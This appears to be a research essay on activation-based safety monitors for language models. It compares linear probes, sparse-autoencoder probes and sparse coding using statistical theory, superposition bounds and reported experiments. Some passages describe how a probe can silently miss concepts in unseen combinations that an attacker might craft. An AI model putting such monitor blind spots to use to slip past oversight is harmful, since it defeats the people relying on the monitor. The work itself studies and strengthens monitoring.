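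Anyone who has the activation can compute the latents by running the encoder. If the latents are not sufficient for the label, no procedure can recover from them everything the activation reveals about the label. An ideal observer who sees only the latents must then do worse on at least one decision, though it may not be one the company cares about.

### Sufficient for an unknown parameter

Ronald Fisher introduced the older meaning of sufficiency around 1920, and it concerns a whole dataset. A statistic S (any quantity computed from the data) is sufficient for an unknown parameter θ if the distribution of the data given S does not depend on θ.

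A coin that lands heads with unknown probability θ is tossed 20 times. Any particular sequence with s heads has probability θˢ(1 − θ)²⁰⁻ˢ. Once the total number of heads is known, all sequences with that total are equally likely whatever θ is, so the order adds no information about θ. The total is therefore a sufficient statistic for θ.

For a monitor, the label differs from request to request, while θ might be the probe's ideal weights, which are the same for all requests. Even if we knew those weights exactly, we would still have some doubt about the label of an ambiguous request. *Likelihood-Free Adaptive Bayesian Inference via Nonparametric Distribution Matching* (2025) proves that, for a given prior, the posterior distribution of θ is a minimal sufficient summary of the data. This result concerns the posterior of the parameter, not the monitor's posterior for the label of one request.

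### The Rao-Blackwell theorem

Let t be any estimate of θ, however crude, and let S be sufficient. Replace t with its average over all datasets that have the same value of S:

t* = E[t | S]

The theorem guarantees that t* has the same average as t and no larger expected squared error. C. R. Rao published a version in 1945, and Blackwell proved it for unbiased estimates, those whose average equals θ, in *Conditional Expectation and Unbiased Sequential Estimation* (1947).

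To prove it, write the error t − θ as (t − t*) + (t* − θ), square it and take the average:

E[(t − θ)²] = E[(t* − θ)²] + E[(t − t*)²]

The cross term disappears because t − t* averages to zero for each value of S, while t* − θ is constant for that value. The last term cannot be negative, so t* is at least as accurate as t. For an unbiased estimate, this is the usual decomposition of variance:

Var(t) = Var(E[t | S]) + E[Var(t | S)]

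Suppose the coin is fair and someone estimates θ from the first toss alone, answering 1 for heads and 0 for tails. This estimate is unbiased and has a variance of 0.25. If s of the 20 tosses were heads, the first toss was heads with probability s/20, so t* = s/20, which has a variance of 0.25/20 = 0.0125. The other 0.2375 of the first estimate's variance came from the arbitrary choice of which toss to use.

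The whole improvement comes from the 19 tosses that the first estimate ignored. Starting with s/20 would give no improvement, because averaging it over datasets with the same total returns s/20. In *Conditional Expectation and the Efficiency of Estimates*, Hoel (1951) similarly argued that under certain regularity conditions Blackwell's method "merely yields a natural estimate".

The proof of the inequality doesn't use sufficiency, but sufficiency guarantees that t* can be computed without knowing θ. For example, the second toss alone is not a sufficient statistic. Because the tosses are independent, averaging the first toss given the second yields θ itself. This "estimate" has zero variance, but nobody can compute it without already knowing θ.

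The theorem also holds for losses other than squared error, as long as they are convex in the estimate. *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* (Parmigiani, 2012) gives a short proof. Cross-entropy is convex as a function of the predicted probability, so the theorem covers it, but it does not cover the number of mistakes at a fixed threshold, which is not convex.

### Does an SAE Rao-Blackwellise a probe?

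The Rao-Blackwell theorem does not by itself show that a probe trained on SAE latents should be at least as good as one trained on the raw activations. Someone could argue that it does because an activation is a mixture of meaningful features and noise, an SAE keeps the features and discards the noise, and the theorem guarantees that averaging out irrelevant variation never hurts.

But the theorem is about averaging an existing estimator's output, given a sufficient statistic of the whole labelled dataset. An SAE probe involves no such averaging, because the encoder transforms each activation separately and the researcher then fits a different probe to the results. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a new estimator fitted to a cleaned-up input will be better.

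The argument can be repaired under two strong assumptions. The latents must be sufficient for the label under every rule that might link activations to labels, and the distribution of the activations must not depend on which rule is true. The latents and labels of the training examples are then together a sufficient statistic for the unknown rule. For any method of training a probe on raw activations, we can average the probe's predictions over all training sets with the same latents and labels. The averaged predictions depend on the training activations only through their latents, and their expected squared error is no larger than the original probe's. This guarantee applies to the averaged procedure, which may differ from an ordinary SAE probe.

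The assumption that the latents are sufficient is also hard to justify. An SAE learns without labels, and its latents are sufficient for every possible label only if the activation can be computed from them. *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for interpretability methods, notes that an SAE is invertible only if its reconstruction loss is zero. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) gives two conditions for exact recovery in an idealised setting: at most k latent variables are active at once, and every set of 2k directions is linearly independent. The three arrows at 120 degrees meet these conditions when only one concept occurs at a time, since any two of the arrows are linearly independent.

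Real SAEs don't meet this standard, so their latents aren't guaranteed to be sufficient for a given label. The missing residual seems to have mattered for the dangerous-biology probe of Bricken, Marcus and colleagues.

A probe that uses only a few chosen latents can lose information even if the full set loses none. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) shows this for a linear autoencoder, where rotating the latents leaves every reconstruction unchanged but can spread a feature across several latents. For example, let two coordinates each be +1 or −1 independently with equal probability, and let the label be the sign of the first. After a 45-degree rotation, the two new coordinates together still determine the label, but the best rule using only one of them is right 75% of the time.

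### A case with no noise left to remove

Suppose harmful and harmless activations follow Gaussian distributions with unknown means μ₁ and μ₀. In both classes, the coordinates are independent and have a known variance of 1. A researcher has n labelled examples of each class. The two sample averages, m₁ and m₀, are sufficient for the unknown means, just as the total was for the coin.

The difference-of-means probe uses m₁ − m₀ as its weights. For any other known shared covariance, the researcher multiplies this difference by the inverse covariance matrix. In both cases, the weights depend on the data only through the sufficient statistics, so Rao-Blackwell averaging leaves the probe unchanged.

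The theorem does help someone who starts with a worse probe. Subtracting a single harmless activation from a single harmful one gives weights with a variance of 2 each. Taking the expected value of these weights given the sample means m₁ and m₀ produces m₁ − m₀, whose weights each have a variance of 2/n, or 0.02 for 100 examples per class. No unbiased estimate of μ₁ − μ₀ has a lower variance.

The assumption of a known covariance is reasonable when unlabelled activations are plentiful. A researcher can estimate their overall covariance, and its inverse gives weights that point in the same direction as weights based on the covariance within each class. A raw-activation probe can therefore also benefit from unlabelled data, without an SAE.

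Dropping a coordinate sets its weight to zero, which removes that weight's variance but introduces an error equal to the true difference between the class means on that coordinate. This helps only if that difference is small. To benefit, a researcher needs some prior knowledge of where the signal lies, even if only that it is confined to a few coordinates. How much this knowledge helps depends on the number of labels.

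Bias can also help without such knowledge. In 1955, Charles Stein discovered that when there are three or more means to estimate, some biased estimates have a lower total squared error on average than the sample averages, whatever the true means are. They do this by shrinking all the estimates together. A probe on raw activations can also use shrinkage, commonly through an L2 penalty, so Stein's result is not a reason to prefer an SAE.

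The defensible version of the denoising argument is that training an SAE on unlabelled data provides prior knowledge about which directions are likely to matter. Kantamneni and colleagues started from a similar hypothesis, that concept-level latents would provide a useful inductive bias when labels are scarce, unbalanced or noisy, or when the test data differ from the training data. Whether they do depends on how concepts are arranged in a language model's activations, which the Rao-Blackwell theorem does not cover.

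## Can a concept be present in activations yet out of a linear probe's reach?

A concept can have its own direction in a model's activations and still be hard for a linear probe to read, because other concepts' directions overlap with it. A nonlinear method that infers which few concepts are present can sometimes read it correctly. In simulations, such a method beat linear probes on concept combinations missing from the training data. On real language models, its measured advantage is less than 0.2 percentage points.

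### Representation and accessibility

Many researchers assume that language models store concepts linearly. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split this assumption into two claims. The first, linear representation, is that each activation x is a sum of concept directions:

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Here m is the number of concepts, aᵢ is the direction of concept i, and zᵢ is its strength in the text, which is zero if the concept is absent. The second claim, linear accessibility, is that every concept i has a probe vector bᵢ for which bᵢ·x, a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, differs from zᵢ by less than a small tolerance ε.

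The first claim does not imply the second. Substituting the sum for x gives

bᵢ·x = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ) over all other concepts j

The first term is the signal and the rest is interference. When concept j is present, it raises the reading for concept i if bᵢ·aⱼ is positive and lowers it if bᵢ·aⱼ is negative.

Overlapping directions do not always cause interference. Let the direction for "cat" be (1, 0) and the direction for "happy" be (0.6, 0.8). The probe vector (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for "happy", so it reads "cat" without interference from "happy". This works because a two-dimensional space contains a nonzero vector perpendicular to the "happy" direction. When there are more concepts than dimensions, the other concepts' directions usually span the whole space, so only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them.

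The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two concepts in one dimension. Each concept is present with probability p, independently of the other, and the activation is the single number h = z₁ − z₂. The best linear estimate of z₁ explains only half of the variance in z₁, however rare the concepts are. ReLU(h) explains 99% when p is 0.01, because it outputs zero instead of a negative number when only the second concept is present.

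This gap disappears if the task is only to detect the first concept. The rule "h is greater than 0.5" fails only when both concepts are present. The activation is then 0, the same as when neither is present, so no decoder could do better. As a ranking score, h has an AUC of 0.995. A concept can therefore be easy to detect with a linear probe even when its strength is hard to measure with one, and a monitor often needs only to detect the concept.

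### How many dimensions each kind of decoder needs

Suppose a model has m concepts, of which at most k are active in any text. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse lists of numbers from few measurements, shows that a nonlinear decoder can recover every concept's strength exactly from a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k), provided the concepts' directions are suitable. Randomly chosen directions are suitable with high probability. The decoder picks the list of strengths with the smallest total absolute value among those that would produce the activation.

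Garg and colleagues proved that linear decoders need more dimensions than nonlinear ones. If k of m concepts are active at once, then up to a constant that depends on the tolerance, any linear decoder needs at least (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions, and k² log m are enough. The number of dimensions therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of active concepts, rather than in proportion to it as with a nonlinear decoder. For both kinds of decoder, it grows only logarithmically with the total number of concepts, so even a linear decoder can read far more concepts than there are dimensions if few are active at once.

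*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million concepts with 100 active at once. The table adds a case with ten active, uses natural logarithms, and sets all unknown constants to one.

| Decoder | Formula | 100 active | 10 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear, enough | k log(m/k) | 920 | 115 |
| Linear, at least | (k²/log k) log(m/k) | 20,000 | 500 |
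| Linear, enough | k² log m | 138,000 | 1,400 |

A typical activation has about 4,000 coordinates. With 100 active concepts, that is more than the nonlinear figure but far less than the linear ones. With ten, it is more than all three. The result therefore depends heavily on how many concepts a real activation contains at once, which nobody knows.

The required number of dimensions grows with k² because interference from the active concepts can add up. To guarantee an error below ε, Garg and colleagues choose random directions so that any two overlap by less than ε/k. The k active concepts then contribute less than ε in total, whatever their signs. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so an overlap of ε/k takes about k²/ε² dimensions. Keeping the overlap that small for every pair among m concepts requires a further factor of log m.

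The lower bound holds because, with too few dimensions, some concept's probe vector must overlap by more than ε/k with at least 2k other concepts' directions. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign. A text that contains exactly k of these same-sign concepts, all at full strength, makes the probe's reading wrong by more than ε.

Garg and colleagues prove that adding a bias and an increasing activation function such as ReLU does not remove this limit for concepts that are either present or absent. An increasing function cannot separate two groups of texts whose weighted sums overlap. The limit therefore also applies to a single SAE latent. They leave two-layer decoders as an open question.

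The figures in the table illustrate growth rates and are not requirements for a real model. The proof that k² log m dimensions are enough includes explicit constants. With those constants and a tolerance of 0.5, its construction uses about 22,000 dimensions for ten active concepts, rather than 1,400.

The lower bound for recovering strengths also holds only above a minimum tolerance, which is about 2.2 for a million concepts with 100 active. Strengths lie between −1 and 1, so a decoder that always outputs zero is never off by more than 1, and the bound is of little use in this case. With ten active concepts, the minimum tolerance is 0.07, so the bound is meaningful.

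### What a monitor needs

The bounds concern a much harder task than monitoring, in which one linear map must read every concept, within the tolerance, for every combination of up to k concepts. The proof of the lower bound finds one concept and one combination for which the map fails. The concept may be one that nobody wants to monitor, and the combination may never occur in a text. Shi and colleagues likewise note that average accuracy on a particular distribution of inputs can behave differently from worst-case accuracy.

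Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, studied this easier problem. He fixed which concepts are active, drew all the directions at random and asked how often a linear decoder fails. The overlaps then have random signs and partly cancel, so the interference grows with √k instead of k. Without noise, the probability of any error above ε is at most δ if

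d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

With a million concepts, 100 of them active, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, this gives about 15,300 dimensions for reading all the concepts at once. A monitor reads only one concept, so we can set m to 1, which reduces the figure to about 4,200.

Even that is conservative. In 4,096 dimensions, each overlap has a standard deviation of 1/64. If 100 other concepts are active at full strength, their total interference has a standard deviation of 10/64, or about 0.16. A threshold of 0.5 is 3.2 standard deviations away, so the probe would raise a false alarm on roughly one text in 1,500. So a linear probe can monitor one concept quite well with 4,096 dimensions, even though the example seemed to need 20,000.

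Vompa calls the connection to language models "speculative", and real concept directions are not random. Concepts that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions. This helps a linear probe on ordinary text, because each concept is evidence for the other, but it may not help with "Christmas in July". Interference could therefore matter most for unusual combinations, which may appear in a monitor's inputs when an attacker combines familiar elements in a new way.

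### A combination missing from training

The three arrows from the first section show how a probe can be perfect in training but fail on a new combination of concepts. A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). Each concept now has a strength between 0 and 1, at most two occur together, and the label is 1 when A's strength is above 0.5. The training texts contain A with B or B with C, but never A with C.

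Comparing the linear score x₁ + 0.58x₂ with 0.5 classifies all of these texts correctly. Each unit of B contributes −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 to the score, and each unit of C contributes −0.5 − 0.5 = −1, so the score equals A's strength minus C's strength. This is enough to label every text correctly because A and C never occur together in training.

Suppose a text contains A at strength 0.7 and C at 0.6. Its activation is (0.4, −0.52) and its score is 0.1, so the probe misses A. If the strengths of A and C are uniformly distributed, the probe misses three quarters of the new texts in which A is above 0.5, but raises no false alarms. Barin-Pacela and colleagues analyse a similar case with three concepts and also find that every error is a miss.

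Training a linear probe on all the combinations would not give it a perfect rule. To read A correctly when B or C is also present, the probe's score must not depend on either of them. In two dimensions, this is possible only if all the probe's weights are zero, in which case it can't detect A either.

A decoder given the three arrows can solve the problem. Because strengths are never negative and at most two concepts are present, the activation (0.4, −0.52) can only come from A at 0.7 and C at 0.6. The decoder is nonlinear because it uses different equations depending on which two arrows the activation lies between. The activation determines the label, but not all of that information is usable by linear probes.

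Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested the same idea with between 50 and 10,000 simulated concepts. They gave each concept a random direction in a space with fewer dimensions than concepts, and labeled each example by whether concept 1's strength was above 0.5. In training, concept 1 occurred only with concepts from the first half of the list. In the out-of-distribution (OOD) test, it occurred only with concepts from the second half, which had appeared in training without concept 1.

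### Solving for the latents afresh

An SAE's encoder computes the latents in one pass. Sparse coding instead runs a separate search for each activation's latents, keeping the dictionary fixed and minimising the same kind of loss that many SAEs minimise in training.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues used an algorithm called FISTA for the search, which starts with every latent at zero. At each step, it adjusts all the latents to reduce the reconstruction error, then moves each one towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest to exactly zero. It typically takes 100 to 300 steps. A later step can switch off a latent that an earlier step switched on by mistake, which a one-pass encoder cannot do. The researchers then trained the same kind of logistic classifier on the latents from each method.

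FISTA reached about 97% out-of-distribution accuracy at every size tested when given the true dictionary. The activations therefore contained enough information to classify the new combinations, but the linear probes failed to extract it.

Nobody has the true dictionary for a real model, so the researchers also learned one from unlabelled activations. They alternated between solving for the latents with the dictionary fixed and improving the dictionary with the latents fixed. With up to 500 concepts, this version had an OOD accuracy of 0.92, against 0.83 for the linear probe. (The paper's conclusion gives the limit as 1,000 concepts.) In a separate test with 100 concepts in 47 dimensions, the learned dictionary reached 0.88 and the linear probe 0.68 once there were at least 1,000 training examples, and every SAE did worse than the linear probe.

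The advantage disappeared at larger sizes, where the linear probe did better. With 10,000 concepts, the correlation between the latents from sparse coding and the true strengths was only about 0.3. For the linear method it was below 0.1, yet that method still predicted the one label with surprisingly high accuracy.

### Is the dictionary or the encoder at fault?

To find out why SAEs failed, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with FISTA. The correlation with the true strengths stayed at about 0.15 to 0.4, compared with 0.75 to 0.95 for sparse coding with its own learned dictionary. They concluded that most of the SAE dictionaries pointed in the wrong directions, which no search over latents could fix.

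Top-k SAEs were an exception when there were few concepts. With 100 concepts, their learned directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. With 5,000 concepts, the similarity was only about 0.2 to 0.35 for both the SAEs and sparse coding.

When the researchers increased the number of training examples from 100 to 1,000, the correlation for sparse coding rose from about 0.5 to 0.98. ReLU and top-k SAEs levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45 even with 100,000 examples, and JumpReLU SAEs got worse with more data.

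The paper is not entirely consistent about the cause. Its appendix also reports that replacing the encoder consistently improved on the original SAEs, especially out of distribution. In the conference proceedings abstract, Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute most of the failure to the encoder and report that solving for the sparse code afresh helps a lot, even with an SAE's dictionary.

The encoder may well cause part of the failure at small sizes. At large sizes, the dictionary must be the main problem for sparse coding, because FISTA succeeded with the true dictionary and failed with a learned one, and nothing else differed between the two runs.

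### Results on real language models

Barin-Pacela and colleagues then compared the methods on eight text-classification datasets, with tasks such as identifying a person's profession or the sentiment of a review. They used activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and trained the sparse methods with 16,384 latents. The mean accuracies over three random seeds were:

| Input to the logistic classifier | Mean accuracy |
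|---|---|
| Latents from sparse coding | 95.79% |
| Raw activations | 95.62% |
| Latents from a top-k SAE | 94.63% |

Sparse coding beat the SAE on all eight datasets and the raw-activation probe on six. But its average advantage over the raw-activation probe was 0.17 points, or fewer than two texts in a test set of 1,000. The standard errors across seeds were 0.06 and 0.04 points, so the difference is probably more than random variation between training runs, but it could change with different datasets.

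On Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, sparse coding scored 92.38%, while the raw-activation probe and the SAE both scored 92.21%. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also write that SAE latents never beat raw activations, but on Gemma the SAE was 0.07 points ahead on one dataset of news topics, a difference smaller than the standard errors.

None of these tests involved new combinations of concepts. The training and test texts came from the same distribution, and the researchers knew of no public benchmark that withholds known combinations in natural text. The results show that sparse coding can run on real activations without losing accuracy, but not whether it would avoid the out-of-distribution failures seen in the simulations, or whether linear probes on real models fail in the same way.

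Other evidence on solving for the latents afresh is mixed. Vompa replaced the activations of Qwen3-4B, an open language model, with reconstructions from several sparse methods and measured how much the model's text-prediction loss increased. The increase was 0.10 with a one-pass top-k SAE and 0.04 with matching pursuit, which picks one direction at a time and subtracts its contribution before picking the next. It was 0.13 with a different method that refined all the latents over 16 steps. He did not train probes on any of these latents.

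The amount of computation is another obstacle. Running FISTA for 200 steps with 16,384 latents takes roughly 15 billion multiplications per token, even when the arithmetic is arranged efficiently, while running Gemma-2-2B itself takes only a few billion.

### Could a nonlinear probe do the same?

In principle, a nonlinear probe on the raw activations can do anything sparse coding can, because FISTA computes its latents from the activation alone. Each step is a matrix multiplication followed by a threshold, much like a neural network layer. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that a trained network with this structure can match FISTA's solutions in 10 to 20 layers.

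The three-arrow example needs far less. A neural network with one small hidden layer can compute the score x₁ + 0.58|x₂|, which equals A's strength whenever A is present with at most one other concept and is never positive when A is absent. Comparing this score with 0.5 gives the right label for every combination, including A with C.

The score x₁ + 0.58|x₂| is hard to learn from the labels, because the linear score x₁ + 0.58x₂ also classifies every training text correctly and only the first score works for A with C. Sparse coding narrows the choice by assuming that every activation is a sum of a few fixed directions. It can learn those directions from texts that contain A with B and texts that contain B with C, then apply them to A with C, which is absent from the training texts.

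A more flexible SAE encoder alone may not be enough to recover concept strengths in new combinations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a hidden layer of 256 units to the encoder in their three-concept case. The encoder recovered the strengths almost perfectly for the combinations in the training data, but it was completely wrong on the new combination because it mapped every new activation to a combination from the training data. A nonlinear probe might fail in the same way, but the researchers did not train one on the raw activations.

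In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) give more reason to think that a deeper network can help when it has enough supervision. They proved that an SAE's one-layer encoder misses some sparse combinations that a better decoder could recover. In simulations with 16 concepts in eight dimensions, three of them active, networks with more layers recovered the concepts' strengths better than the SAE encoder. But they trained these networks on the true strengths of all 16 concepts, while someone building a monitor usually has labels for only one.

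On real models, *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) reports that nonlinear probes could improve accuracy in preliminary tests but did not change the study's conclusions. Such an improvement is hard to interpret because, as *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) points out, a very flexible probe can succeed through its own computation instead of revealing structure already in the model. This is a serious problem for a researcher studying how a model represents a concept, but it matters less to a company that wants to catch attacks, as long as the probe works on new data.

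A fair test of sparse coding would therefore compare it with a tuned nonlinear probe on the raw activations, and test both on combinations of concepts left out of training. Beating a linear probe shows only that some nonlinear function helps. If sparse coding also beat the nonlinear probe, that would be evidence for its assumption that activations are sums of a few fixed directions. The result would depend on the number of labels, because a flexible probe could learn this structure from enough varied examples, while sparse coding assumes it from the start.

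## Can a lossy transformation win when labelled examples are few?

A transformation that discards information about a label can make a probe more accurate when labels are scarce. A probe with thousands of weights needs many labelled examples to estimate them well. With too few, errors in the weights can reduce accuracy more than the lost information would. But the transformation has to keep the part of the activation that predicts the label, and a small labelled set may not be enough to identify that part.

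An SAE can draw on unlabelled activations when labelled ones are few. If a researcher computes a transformation from 100 labelled activations alone, fitting a probe to the result is just another way to train a classifier on those 100 examples. An SAE's weights, however, depend on millions or billions of other activations. The SAE adds no information about any single request, but it gives the researcher indirect knowledge of how activations are distributed, such as which directions recur. A hundred examples in 4,096 dimensions reveal little about that distribution.

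### A worked example

Suppose harmful and harmless activations are equally common, and each class is Gaussian with independent noise of variance 1 in each of d coordinates. If we put the origin halfway between the two class means, the harmful mean is μ and the harmless mean is −μ, each at distance m from the origin.

A researcher fits a difference-of-means probe on n labels, half from each class. Its weight vector w is half the difference between the two sample averages. Each weight equals the matching coordinate of μ plus an error with variance 1/n.

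The probe calls a new activation x harmful when w·x is positive. For harmful requests, w·x has mean w·μ and standard deviation |w|, the length of w. The errors in the weights mostly cancel in w·μ, which stays close to m². They do not cancel in the length, because squared errors only add up, so |w|² is about m² + d/n. The share of requests on the correct side of zero is therefore

accuracy ≈ Φ(m² / √(m² + d/n))

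where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

With m = 2, d = 4,096 and 100 labels, the noise term d/n is about 41, about ten times the signal term m² = 4. The ratio is 4/6.71 ≈ 0.60, and the accuracy is 72.5%. A transformation that keeps only 16 coordinates and lowers m² from 4 to 3 reduces the noise term to 0.16 and raises the accuracy to 95.4%.

| Labels | Raw activation (4,096 coordinates) | Transformed (16 coordinates) |
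|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57.8% | 91.9% |
| 100 | 72.5% | 95.4% |
| 1,000 | 92.0% | 95.8% |
| 10,000 | 97.2% | 95.8% |
| 100,000 | 97.7% | 95.8% |

The curves cross where the two ratios are equal. Squaring both gives 16/(4 + 4096/n) = 9/(3 + 16/n), which holds at n ≈ 3,050. By then the transformed probe has practically reached its ceiling of Φ(√3), or 95.8%, while the raw probe is still improving towards Φ(2), or 97.7%. The transformed probe's ceiling is lower because the transformation discards information that more labels can't recover.

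The example assumes that the 16 coordinates are good ones. If the signal were spread evenly over all 4,096, any 16 of them would hold 1/256 of m², and a probe on those 16 would reach only 55% accuracy even with unlimited labels.

### Activations with uneven variance

The example also puts the raw probe at an unusual disadvantage, because the noise is equally strong in all 4,096 directions. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and very little in most. If the noise in direction i has variance vᵢ, the error in the probe's weight for that direction has variance vᵢ/n. This error multiplies noise of variance vᵢ in the new activation, so the term d/n becomes (v₁² + v₂² + …)/n.

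Suppose 100 directions, including the one that carries the signal, have a variance of 1 and the other 3,996 have a variance of 0.01. The sum of the squared variances is then about 100 instead of 4,096. With 100 labels, the raw probe now reaches 96.3%, which beats the transformed probe. The raw probe overtakes it near 54 labels instead of 3,050.

Indirect evidence suggests that real variance is this concentrated. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) measured the variance of latents in SAEs with 16,384 latents each. For three language models, 43 to 78 directions accounted for 90% of the variance.

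Uneven variance can also hurt the raw probe. A single direction with a variance of 100 and no connection to the label adds 10,000 to the sum, more than all 4,096 directions in the original example combined. A researcher can find such a direction in unlabelled activations and scale it down before fitting the probe, and a fair comparison should allow for that.

### Choosing the useful coordinates with labels

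A probe can also pick out the useful coordinates from the labels. Suppose three quarters of the signal is spread evenly over 16 of the 4,096 raw coordinates, so that each of the 16 has a true weight of 0.43. With 100 labels, the estimated weights have errors of about 0.1. Keeping the 16 largest estimates then finds about 13 of the useful coordinates and gives an accuracy of roughly 93%, close to the 95.4% that knowing the right 16 in advance would give. With ten labels, the errors are about 0.32, and the same procedure finds only about one of the 16.

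Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, proved that if a few coordinates are enough for a good classifier, the number of labels needed by logistic regression with an L1 penalty grows only logarithmically with the total number of coordinates. It also grows polynomially with the number of useful coordinates and the size of their weights. Going from 4,096 coordinates to 16,384 latents raises the logarithm by a sixth.

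Learners whose predictions don't change when the data are rotated can do much worse than L1-regularised ones. Ng proved that for any such learner there is a problem where the label depends only on whether one coordinate exceeds a threshold, yet the learner needs a number of labels at least proportional to the total number of coordinates. These learners include L2-regularised logistic regression, support vector machines with the usual kernels, neural networks trained from a rotation-symmetric random start, and the difference-of-means probe. In Ng's simulations with 100 training examples and one useful coordinate, the L1 classifier's error stayed very low with up to 1,000 coordinates, while the L2 classifier's error rose quickly towards 50%.

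Ng's lower bound is for the worst case. He notes that support vector machines can work well even in infinitely many dimensions if the gap between the classes is large compared with the spread of the data. Irrelevant coordinates do harm by adding to that spread, so those with tiny variance do little harm. The bound therefore doesn't rule out that a raw probe needs few labels on real activations.

An L1 penalty helps a probe on raw activations only if the signal lies in a few coordinates, which superposition makes unlikely. An SAE might supply better coordinates. If the monitored concept matches a handful of latents, an L1-penalised probe on the latents can find them with few labels.

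Using an SAE does not by itself solve the problem of rotation. Ng's list of rotation-invariant methods includes any that first apply principal component analysis or independent component analysis, a relative of sparse coding, because the directions they find rotate with the data. The directions an SAE finds also rotate with the data if it is trained by plain gradient descent from a rotation-symmetric random start. If the activations formed a perfectly round cloud, no direction would stand out, so no amount of unlabelled data would identify the useful one. For an SAE to help, the activations must have some structure, and the label must follow it.

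### Learning directions from unlabelled data

The idea of an SAE probe is older than language models. In *Self-taught Learning*, Raina, Battle and colleagues (2007) proposed learning features from unlabelled data that need not share the labelled data's classes or source. For example, random internet images might help someone classify photographs when only a few are labelled. The method learns a dictionary from the unlabelled data by sparse coding, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues later did, then trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled examples' latents. Replacing the solver that computes these latents with a one-pass encoder gives an SAE probe.

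Lee, Raina and colleagues (2009), in *Exponential Family Sparse Coding with Applications to Self-taught Learning*, measured a crossover much like the one in the Gaussian example. Their task was to recognise cars in laser scans of a car park. Each input was a grid of 200 counts, and they learned the dictionary from 31,000 unlabelled grids. The test errors were:

| Labelled examples | Raw counts | Sparse latents | Both together |
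|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34.2% | 23.7% | 25.2% |
| 10 | 22.4% | 20.2% | 20.7% |
| 20 | 18.4% | 19.2% | 16.9% |

With four labels, the sparse latents cut the error by almost a third. With 20 labels, the raw counts did slightly better than the latents, and giving the classifier both worked best. This is what one would expect if the latents are easier to learn from but leave out some information.

The benefit depended on a suitable model of the data. These results come from a version of sparse coding designed for counts. Ordinary sparse coding, which minimises squared error as most SAEs do, did worse than the raw counts at all three sizes, with an error of 28.7% at 20 labels. Squared error is a more natural choice for activations, which are continuous, but the result shows that a poor transformation can hurt even with four labels.

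In the researchers' text experiments, raw word counts never overtook the transformation. The researchers learned a dictionary from 470,000 news articles and used it to classify web pages and newsgroup posts by their word counts. The dictionary lowered the error from 29.6% to 25.4% with four labelled documents and from 18.4% to 15.2% with 20. The raw counts might have caught up with more labels, but the tests stopped at 20.

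### When unlabelled data cannot help

Knowing the distribution of activations helps only if that distribution is related to the label. *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (Ben-David, Lu and Pál, 2008) makes no assumption about that relation. It compares an ordinary learner with one given the exact input distribution, as if it had infinitely many unlabelled examples.

In the simplest case Ben-David and colleagues consider, the input is a single number and the label is 1 when that number is at or below an unknown threshold. The ordinary learner puts its threshold at the largest number labelled 1. The informed learner, which knows the distribution of inputs, puts its threshold at the point that halves the probability between that number and the smallest number labelled 0. About 6,000 labels are enough for the ordinary learner to have at most 0.05% error with 95% confidence. The informed learner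 needs between about 2,300 and 3,700. Perfect knowledge of the distribution therefore saves about half the labels, and Ben-David and colleagues proved that no method can save much more.

The reason is that stretching the number line can turn any smooth distribution into a uniform one while every threshold remains a threshold. The distribution's shape therefore gives no clue about where the threshold is. Ben-David and colleagues proved a similar limit for unions of intervals and conjectured that the saving is at most a constant factor for every family of classifiers.

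Singh and colleagues (2008), however, identified large classes of problems in which unlabelled data help significantly when labels are limited, in *Unlabeled Data*. Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2013), in *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help*, also argued against the view that the savings in labels are generally marginal. In 2019, Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues wrote in *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?* that it was still not fully understood when unlabelled data bring an improvement.

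Ben-David and colleagues show that the best boundary between two labels can run through the region where examples are densest, even when each label has its own tidy cluster. Take two equally common Gaussian classes with variance 1, centred on 0 and 2. Their sum has a single peak at 1, which is also where the best boundary lies. A learner that makes the common assumption that examples in the same cluster share a label, and so looks for a boundary where examples are sparse, will put it somewhere else.

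An SAE relies on a similar assumption, that the monitored concept aligns with directions that reduce reconstruction error. A concept that is rare in the SAE's training text or changes the activation only slightly may get no latent of its own. Training on unlabelled data would then cause the SAE to discard the signal, and more of the same data might not recover it.

Causality gives another test for whether unlabelled data can help. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) assumes that the mechanism turning a cause into an effect is independent of how often each cause occurs. Under this assumption, if the task is to predict an effect from its cause, more unlabelled examples of the cause give no information about the mechanism. *On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning* (2025) finds that these extra examples may even slow learning.

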